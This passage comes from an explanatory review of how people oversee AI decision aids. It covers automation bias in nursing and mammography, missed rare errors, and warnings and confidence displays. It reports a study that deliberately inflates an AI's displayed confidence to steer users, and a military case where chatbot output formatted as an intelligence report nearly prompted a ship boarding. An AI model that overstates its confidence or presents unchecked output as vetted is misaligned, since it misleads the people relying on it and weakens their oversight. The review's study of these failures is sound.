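These percentages describe the ratings, not the share of patients judged correctly, so a fall of 120% is possible. It can be pictured as a reversal. Suppose nurses without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and stable patients a 4, a gap of three points. If the gap shrank by 120%, it would be −0.6, and the nurses would be slightly more worried about the stable patients than the emergencies.

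The algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses working alone judged easily. When nurses saw its misleading predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for stable patients and stable patients for emergencies. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were right. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, and do not attribute the errors to laziness or a decision to defer to the AI. For instance, a nurse who has just read that the risk is low might put a fast pulse down to anxiety and never consider that the patient is bleeding.

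The display may have contributed. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and notes that did not support it had very little influence on people's ratings. A less prominent display might do less harm. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects against misleading predictions.

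Developers often test an algorithm by itself or report only the average performance of the people who use it. An average can hide what happened to the nurses. Suppose 95% of predictions improved the nurses' performance by 60% and the other 5% made it 108% worse, the midpoints of the two ranges. The nurses would still do about 52% better on average, and a hospital that saw only this figure would not know that in one case out of 20 the nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a stable patient.

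Morey and colleagues developed joint activity testing to reveal such cases before a hospital or airline adopts a tool. Testers choose a range of difficult cases, some on which the algorithm does well, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it fails. People similar to the intended users then judge the cases with and without the tool. Testers report the results separately for each level of algorithm performance, so a large drop in people's performance on a few cases remains visible.

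The method's developers acknowledge that it is slow, expensive and hard to run without expertise. They also warn that no set of test cases covers everything that can happen in use, and that fixing the failures a test reveals can introduce new ones. They report that every joint test they have run revealed significant vulnerabilities, although most of their projects had only 20 to 30 participants. A hospital can also learn from a test that some predictions will mislead its nurses without the nurses gaining any way to recognise those predictions.

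### Radiologists at three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience helps people spot wrong outputs. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

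| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a test using only correct suggestions would have missed the effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

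These figures are not estimates of error rates in real clinics. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and they made 30% of the main set wrong. Every mammogram was rated with a suggestion, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice but doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals for further research, not as demonstrated effects.

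An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests that some readers miss an AI system's errors because they hardly look at the evidence, rather than weighing it and rejecting it. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

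False alarms may be easier for an expert to catch. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features, such as a normal widening where a vessel branches. Inexperienced readers judged 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

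Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the experts' complete resistance may be partly luck. Another plausible reason is that a false mark shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert who looks there can recognise a normal vessel. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reader has to search the whole image as they would without the AI.

Even when people take a second look, they may not check much. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Some had changed a rating because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI, so their extra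 confidence did not mean they had found more evidence in the image.

### Inputs the system has not seen before

People might do better than software on unfamiliar inputs, since they know about more than the training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested this with online workers. In one task, the workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained a simple model for each of these tasks without any defendants under about 25, then included younger defendants in the test. The training data had no one that young, but the workers were familiar with people of that age. In a third task, the workers guessed someone's profession from an online biography, and the unfamiliar inputs were short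 biographies.

The models' accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on younger defendants and by seven on short biographies. The workers were right only about 60% of the time when they judged defendants without the model. When they used it, they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions for younger defendants than for older ones. Workers using the model were occasionally slightly more accurate than the model alone on younger defendants, which did not happen with older ones.

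This is modest evidence that people can notice when a model is given cases it handles poorly. But the workers also agreed less with the model's predictions about young defendants in general, so some of the improvement may have come from wariness rather than from recognising particular mistakes. By contrast, people agreed with the model more on short biographies, possibly because these give people, as well as the model, less information.

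Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2021) found a similar problem in *You'd Better Stop!* Their participants relied more on the model for unfamiliar inputs, where they felt less sure of themselves. Taking advice is reasonable when unsure of the answer, but the same unfamiliarity had also made the model's advice worse. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions comparable results from pathology, where an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on the hard cases.

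People therefore seem more likely to catch errors on inputs that are unusual for the AI system but familiar to them. An experienced transplant nurse would probably question a high score for a heart transplant patient with a fast pulse, because a fast pulse is normal after the transplant. If nobody on the ward has seen a patient's disease before, the nurse has no independent expectation to compare with the score.

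People can also experiment by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. Liu and colleagues let some participants do this. The participants found it useful, but it did not improve their decisions. Those predicting whether someone would reoffend became more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

### Failures that hardly ever happen

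Most systems in use are wrong much less often than the fake AI in the mammogram experiment, which makes their errors harder to catch. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals towards the end of long watches. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps.

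Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied the same weakness in people supervising automation. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system that corrected engine faults. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. The difficulty largely disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so the people who missed failures could evidently see them but had stopped looking often enough.

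Even people who are actively searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a session where half showed cancer missed 12%.

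An operator who reasons correctly will let through a larger share of a more reliable system's errors, even when paying full attention. Suppose that something looks slightly odd about 60% of a system's wrong outputs and 6% of its right ones. If one output in five is wrong, an odd-looking output has a 71% chance of being wrong, and the operator should override it. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is only 9%, and overriding it would usually do harm. The operator can avoid letting through more errors only by checking odd-looking outputs against a source other than the system before deciding, which takes time.

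### Losing trust and losing skill

Noticing an error can make people trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose whether to bet on it or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

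The loss of trust may be brief. Patricia Kahr and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases with advice from an AI that was occasionally wrong. Participants' stated trust fell after an error but soon recovered, and they followed the advice significantly less only if the error came early. A mistake on a nurse's first day with a tool may therefore matter more than the same mistake a year later. Neither experiment suggests that people respond to an error by working out which other outputs are wrong for the same reason, which would be the useful thing to learn from it.

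People also fail to recognise when an AI is right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors could consult the model as they liked, so some may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

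Operators who rely on a system for long enough may lose the ability to check it, as Bainbridge warned. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, after doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

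That is a large drop, about a fifth of the original rate, but the study only compared two periods. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them, and nobody knows how long such an effect lasts. The study also measured doctors' work without AI, not whether they could catch an AI's mistakes. The two are closely related because a doctor can catch an adenoma that the AI has missed only by finding it without help.

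### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the account to four people familiar with the episode, two of whom said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship.

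An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

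The second step probably made the error much harder to catch. A raw chatbot answer might have prompted someone to ask where it came from, but in the standard format it looked like the work of analysts who had already asked that question. Readers had no sign that the report's central claim came from a chatbot, so even an officer well aware of automation bias would have had no particular reason to be on guard.

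Officials did catch the mistake in the report, which one source said "almost started a war". Shortly before the planned boarding, they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced the report and called off the operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not report where it was bound. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. None of these accounts explains what prompted the officials to look again, which would be the most useful detail for making such checks routine. The sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in the Pacific that supplied the information responded to CNN's questions.

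The officials found the error by going back to the evidence, not by noticing something wrong with the report. They had time because a boarding takes hours to prepare. The case doesn't show how often people catch such errors, since false reports that nobody checks are much less likely to become news. According to Schuler, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

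### Guessing what a language model can do

Users of an early-warning tool can at least learn how well it works, because it does only one job, but a language model will attempt almost anything, so its users have to guess from a few experiences how it will do on a new request. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people a question and whether a model had answered it correctly, then asked how this changed their expectations about another question. They collected nearly 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

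People generalised consistently enough that the researchers could train software to predict their conclusions. For example, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem will expect it to solve an easy one. This inference works well for human colleagues, who can nearly always do the easy problem if they can do the hard one. It works less well for language models, which can solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one.

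The researchers then calculated how models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than less capable ones. People do not trust a weak model with important questions because it fails often, but a strong model impresses them enough that they also give it questions it gets wrong.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) that people judge AI by how hard a task would be for a human. Their participants treated failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, though such a failure need not mean that. This may be one reason trust falls so sharply after a visible error. An AI that miscounts the letters in a word looks incompetent, even if the mistake has nothing to do with its ability to summarise a contract.

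In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models and found no level of difficulty low enough to guarantee correct answers, so users can't rule out errors by relying on models only for easy tasks. Newer versions within a family also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible but wrong answers. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right.

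All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the specific failures are out of date. Failures may still be hard to predict, because users of better models see fewer mistakes to learn from. Users can also misjudge whether a model is helping. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Better tools have probably changed the 19% figure since then, but the developers' error about their own speed is a reason not to rely on users' impressions.

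### When people do catch errors

Reviews of ordinary performance suggest that adding a person to an AI system can be useful, although the experiments so far could give the opposite impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared clinicians working with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit. In the Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes, with almost 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading by two radiologists, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women.

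These results are compatible with the failures described above. A team can do better on average because the AI is usually right, even if its human member rarely catches the AI's mistakes. Strong and colleagues caution that most studies measured short-term performance on a task and few followed patients. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports, so few could show whether clinicians trusted the AI in the right cases.

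People seem to catch errors most reliably when the error draws their attention to something they can judge themselves, as when the AI showed expert readers a harmless blood vessel. They also do better when failures are frequent or erratic enough to keep them watching, and when watching is their only task, as in the flight simulator. People who estimated apartment prices with a faulty model did better when they formed their own opinion first. The officials who stopped the boarding had the original evidence and enough time to examine it.

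A ward nurse on a night shift meets few of these conditions. The tool's most dangerous error is a falsely low score, which gives the nurse nothing specific to check, and the nurse has many other tasks and sees the score before forming an opinion. But the nurse can look at the patient, which participants in the nurse experiment could not do, so the experiment may underestimate how well nurses do on a ward, at least those with time to go to the bedside. General teaching about AI does not seem to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

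Operators are in an even worse position when a tool performs poorly overall. Sánchez describes a sepsis model used in hospitals that had an AUROC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. A doctor can notice when one score contradicts a patient's condition, but someone has to compare hundreds of scores with what happened to the patients to notice that the scores as a whole are barely informative.

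### Measuring how many errors operators catch

The most useful missing figure is the share of a system's natural errors that operators catch in everyday work, where errors occur at their real rate. Laboratory studies inflate the error rate because studying rare errors requires very large experiments. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a catch rate of 30% from one of 50% takes about 93 wrong outputs in each group. If 1% of outputs are wrong, each group has to process about 9,300 outputs. Most laboratories can't process that many, but a screening programme like the Swedish one could.

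In such a study, clinicians would record their judgement on a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's output. After follow-up showed who was right, researchers could calculate Schemmer's relative self-reliance, the rate at which people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. If it were 90%, clinicians would be a safeguard against the AI's errors. If they gave up the right answer in most such cases, as the nurses in effect did, the AI's advice would be leading them to discard the knowledge the hospital relied on to correct it.

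Recording an opinion first may make clinicians more resistant to the AI's influence, so a second group would have to see the AI's output from the start, as usual. The researchers could then compare how often each group made the same mistake as the AI. They would also need to report missed cancers and false alarms separately, because radiologists who dismissed nearly every false alarm could still miss most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

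## Do warnings and confidence figures make people rely on AI in the right cases?

The nurses who followed misleading predictions about intensive care patients had no warning about which ones to doubt. A monitor that flagged those predictions would have helped only if the nurses had treated the flagged cases differently. Researchers can study how people respond to such flags on its own by giving them an accurate warning or confidence figure and observing how they use it.

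### Making the same correction everywhere

When an AI predicts a quantity, people can adjust the figure instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) studied how people make these adjustments. An algorithm may predict well on inputs like its training data (inliers) but go badly wrong when it has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones (outliers). People should then adjust its predictions more on outliers, but the researchers expected them to adjust both by similar amounts.

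Suppose a model learned to estimate prices from houses of 80 to 200 square metres. Its estimates are $10,000 too low for houses in that range and $60,000 too low for a 350-square-metre house. A buyer who adds $30,000 to every estimate is $20,000 too high on the ordinary houses and $30,000 too low on the large one. The researchers measured this kind of gap as the absolute deviation from the best possible prediction.

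In the first online experiment, participants saw only inliers, only outliers, or a mixture. The gap was 143% to 176% larger with the mixture, so an average gap of $10,000 would grow to between $24,000 and $28,000. People could evidently find a reasonable correction for either kind of input alone, but they failed to switch between two corrections when the inputs were mixed.

In the second experiment, a warning marked outliers and an endorsement marked inliers. The warning cut the average gap by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. Together, they would shrink a $26,000 gap to about $13,000. If the two experiments are comparable, that is still larger than the $10,000 gap for people who dealt with only one kind of input.

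The improvement was larger with both messages than with the warning alone. This is a little surprising, because if every outlier carries a warning, an input without one must be an inlier. The difference suggests that people read too little into the absence of a warning. But an endorsement is riskier than a warning when the detector is imperfect. The energy score described earlier missed a third of unfamiliar images at its usual setting, and each of those would have reached the operator with a recommendation to trust the output.

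A third experiment included "fringeliers", inputs with features just outside the range of the training data, such as a house of 205 square metres. A strict range check triggers the same warning for this house as for one of 350 square metres, although the model's estimate is probably almost as good as for a house of 195. People who made a large correction after every warning would make such estimates worse. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that the messages remained effective with these inputs. A range check is easy to build, but it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a very large house with one bedroom.

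### Confidence that changes from case to case

A confidence figure can vary continuously, so it could in principle guide people more finely than a warning. The most encouraging evidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw a continually updated confidence figure.

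Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who persists with the wrong response makes the stall worse. The aircraft's behaviour gave pilots evidence against a wrong diagnosis, and a low confidence figure presumably made them readier to act on that evidence.

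*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people can respond sensibly to an AI's confidence without making better decisions. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with the right answers, each worker judged 40 people, first alone and then with the AI. Some workers saw how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The researchers checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy.

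The workers who saw the confidence figures relied on the AI much more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The figures therefore gave people's trust what Lee and See call resolution, but they did not make the final decisions more accurate. On average, the workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

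Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. The workers mostly agreed with the AI already when it was confident, and were no more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. For example, if the AI is right on 55% of its least confident cases and a worker is right on 52% of them, a worker who relies on their own judgment in those cases loses three percentage points of accuracy. Some workers also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use. That version was only about one percentage point less accurate than the full model, and the extra knowledge made no significant difference.

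The experiment had only nine workers in each of its eight groups, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Similar figures did help people in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) also found a gain, among 201 people who identified plants and animals in photographs. They were right 52% of the time with a ranked list of the AI's suggestions, and 57% of the time when the list also showed the probability of each suggestion. Always choosing the AI's first suggestion would have been right 59% of the time.

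There is less evidence from doctors. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked 33 radiologists to look for pneumonia in X-rays before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Each radiologist read nine X-rays with an AI that raised an alert when its confidence was unusually high or low, and nine with an AI that did not. The alerts had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

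The alerts had little room to improve the radiologists' answers in this test. The radiologists already saw the confidence as a number, so they hardly needed an alert to recognise that 51% is low and 99% is high. They also answered correctly without help on about seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence.

Radensky and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight physicians about other alerts, including one that appeared when an X-ray looked like a child's, a type the model had rarely seen. The four who were not radiologists all wanted this alert, but only one of the four radiologists did. One physician called an AI that makes excuses for itself "more of a nuisance than anything". Four of the eight said the alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion, and a physician who does this every time will also discard correct suggestions. In an experiment by Harini Suresh and colleagues that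 the paper cites, people given information about a model's training data followed fewer of its wrong recommendations on abnormal images. Their accuracy on those images did not improve, presumably because they had no better answer of their own.

### A display that helps with one model and hurts with another

In the experiments so far, the AI was about as good as the people using it, or better. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers varied the AI's quality in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023). Their 135 participants identified objects in 192 blurry images, first alone and then with one of three classifiers. The best classifier was better than people, the middle one was about as good, and the worst was much worse. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded darker green for higher confidence.

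| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer with confidence shown | Odds of switching away from one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |
| About as good as people | No significant change | 41% higher |
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |

These effects are smaller than they may look. If people would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the display would raise their accuracy to 82% with the best classifier and lower it to about 75% with the worst. But the display made people switch more often where they should have switched less. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence was misleading, because it had the largest calibration error of the three, but they could not separate this effect from that of its low accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have had their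 own effect.

If that suspicion is right, a display that helps hospital staff today could lead them to wrong answers once a new scanner makes the confidence figures inaccurate.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

An accurate confidence figure may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, reasoned that if people give good advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by exaggerating the confidence shown with it. They first collected thousands of responses to advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice was right about 80% of the time, but people changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. On the income task, the advice raised their accuracy only from 70.1% to 73.6%.

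The researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice and another to predict by how much. They then used these predictions to choose a new confidence figure for each piece of advice:

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(αL + β)))

Here L is the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, and the software adjusts the numbers α and β to make the predicted human decisions as good as possible. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. With α = 2 and β = 0, advice with a confidence of 70% appears as 84%, and 90% appears as 99%. New participants made better final decisions when they saw exaggerated advice.

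Exaggerating the AI's confidence misleads the user, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their method is not suitable for practical use and present it as evidence that designers need to study how people respond. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive along with right advice, and their model of human behaviour predicted that people would respond most often to wrong advice given with high confidence. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration, but a nurse who notices that predictions marked 84% come true 70% of the time may start to discount every figure, including the accurate ones. The method also corrects for the average user, so it would push someone who already follows the AI too readily to rely on it even more.

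### Too much weight on one's own judgement

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked more closely at why people underuse confident predictions. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with probabilities from the language model GPT-4o to help them. If a calibrated AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, anyone who simply agrees will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were right significantly less often than if they had simply agreed with it.

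Someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly multiplies their odds:

final odds = odds from the AI × strength of one's own evidence

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. The reader also has a vague memory that they would be twice as likely to have if the statement were false. The final odds are 9 × ½, or 4.5 to 1, so the reader should still answer "true". A reader who treats the memory as 20 times as likely if the statement is false gets odds of 9 × 1/20, or 0.45 to 1, and answers "false". Agarwal and colleagues found that participants mostly made this kind of mistake. They gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight but were overconfident in their own evidence.

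Participants also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. This barely harmed their own judgement, so hiding the prediction to keep up their effort would have lowered accuracy overall. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those uncertain cases barely improved accuracy.

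The researchers worked out these policies from one set of participants and tested five of the policies on another set. Each policy's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its actual accuracy. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they also estimated that with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI.

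An earlier paper by Agarwal, Moehring and two other colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same white patch, treating their opinions as independent counts the patch twice and overstates the evidence for pneumonia.

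These results and those of the nurse experiment, in which people followed predictions too readily, can both be true, because a person who always moves halfway towards the AI's answer will underuse good predictions and still be misled by bad ones. Raising or lowering that person's overall trust fixes one problem and worsens the other.

### What "59 percent" means to a soldier

People may also draw different conclusions from the same number. In *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, published in War on the Rocks, military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a small drone finding three men a kilometre from a platoon. The software rates the men 59% likely to be hostile, and a soldier can investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson argue that one soldier will read 59% as a coin toss and another as close to a certainty,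 depending on their temperament and experience.

The scenario is a hypothetical used to make an argument, but the ambiguity is real. If the figure is accurate, 41 of every 100 such groups are not hostile. A 59% chance that a group is hostile is ample reason to take another look but a very poor basis for a strike, so a soldier has to judge whether the figure is high enough for a particular action, not just whether it is high or low. Eichler and Thompson want the military to teach soldiers about probability and cognitive biases, and to assign each unit an "application translator" who understands the software.

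A designer could also change how the display shows confidence. Zhang and colleagues showed it as the number of correct predictions out of 10, because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues found that reducing the AI's assessments to three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as giving the exact probability. But they presented the levels as probabilities, so the result does not show how people would respond to colours or words. A yellow light for everything between 51% and 75% would avoid giving the soldier a misleadingly precise number, but it would also hide differences within that range that could matter.

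### How false alarms change people's responses

Even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and people adjust how often they respond. In a study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), alarms of varying reliability interrupted students during a demanding task. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were real.

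This habit can reverse the usual advice about where to set a monitor's threshold, because operators can find fewer unfamiliar inputs with a more sensitive monitor. In the earlier example, the loose threshold caught 95 of 100 unfamiliar inputs, but only 16% of its alarms were real. An operator who responds to a random 16% of those alarms will find about 15 of the 100 inputs. The strict threshold caught only 50, but 83% of its alarms were real, so an operator who responds to a random 83% of them will find about 42.

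False alarms can also affect behaviour when no alarm sounds. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and an automated aid that watched for system faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less responsive to alarms and less willing to rely on the aid while it was silent, whereas misses seemed to have only the latter effect.

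Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders in the electronic records of primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. The reminders did not come from an AI, and visits with more reminders may differ in other ways, but the study observed professionals at work over a long period.

Professionals do not always learn to ignore alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined almost 500 collision alerts from US air traffic control and found that nearly half were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. This may be because controllers can see both aircraft on the radar and judge an alert within seconds. If so, false alarms should do less harm where checking is quick, and a nurse who has to walk to the other end of the ward to check an alarm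 is more likely to start guessing whether it is real.

People who have learned to ignore an alarm may be slow to pay attention to it again. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews evidence that people react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes and that their trust can lag well behind changes in its reliability. A hospital that fixes a bad alarm threshold should therefore expect some staff to keep ignoring the improved alarms for a while.

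### Intervening only when trust looks wrong

Systems can reduce the number of messages by showing them only to people who seem to need them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection could become less reliable when the weather changed. The software tracked how participants relied on the automatic inspection. If someone seemed to believe wrongly that the drone would do better or worse than they would, the software showed a cue prompting them to reconsider. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a 2025 paper that reviews this work, reports that the cues improved trust and the joint performance of person and drone. It adds that constantly monitoring such information can increase people's workload.

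Other designs use people's own reports of their trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that self-reported trust predicted how people would treat the next recommendation, and that very high or very low trust led to poor choices. Its assistant therefore intervenes only when trust rises above one threshold or falls below another. For example, it offers a user with very low trust extra information supporting its prediction.

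The most elaborate attempt is CRiDiT, a chatbot that continually compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe how it works:

1. For the system's trustworthiness, M, the software divides its belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the first share plus half of the third. With 85% on "trustworthy" and 15% on "undecided", M is 0.925.
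2. For the user's trust, H, it combines whether the user accepts each answer with the user's ratings of reliability, predictability and self-confidence. Accepting or rejecting counts for about 85% of the result.
3. It calculates the gap, H − M. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust.
4. In a case of over-trust, the user sees a warning to verify the output carefully. In a case of under-trust, the message is that the system performs well in general and the user can rely on it. The language model may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer.

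The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. Fifteen people used the chatbot, five on each kind of task, for 144 steps in total. Much of the system was not yet automatic. A hidden observer inserted flaws into some answers, judged how serious the flaws were and chose when to send the language model an instruction.

The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps (71.5%), so the system classified users' trust as poorly calibrated most of the time. This was partly because M started at 0.925 for everyone, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions therefore began in the state where the prescribed message encourages people to rely on the system, before anyone had evidence of how well it did the task. The lower threshold for legal tasks was meant to make the system most sensitive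 there, but legal tasks triggered it least often.

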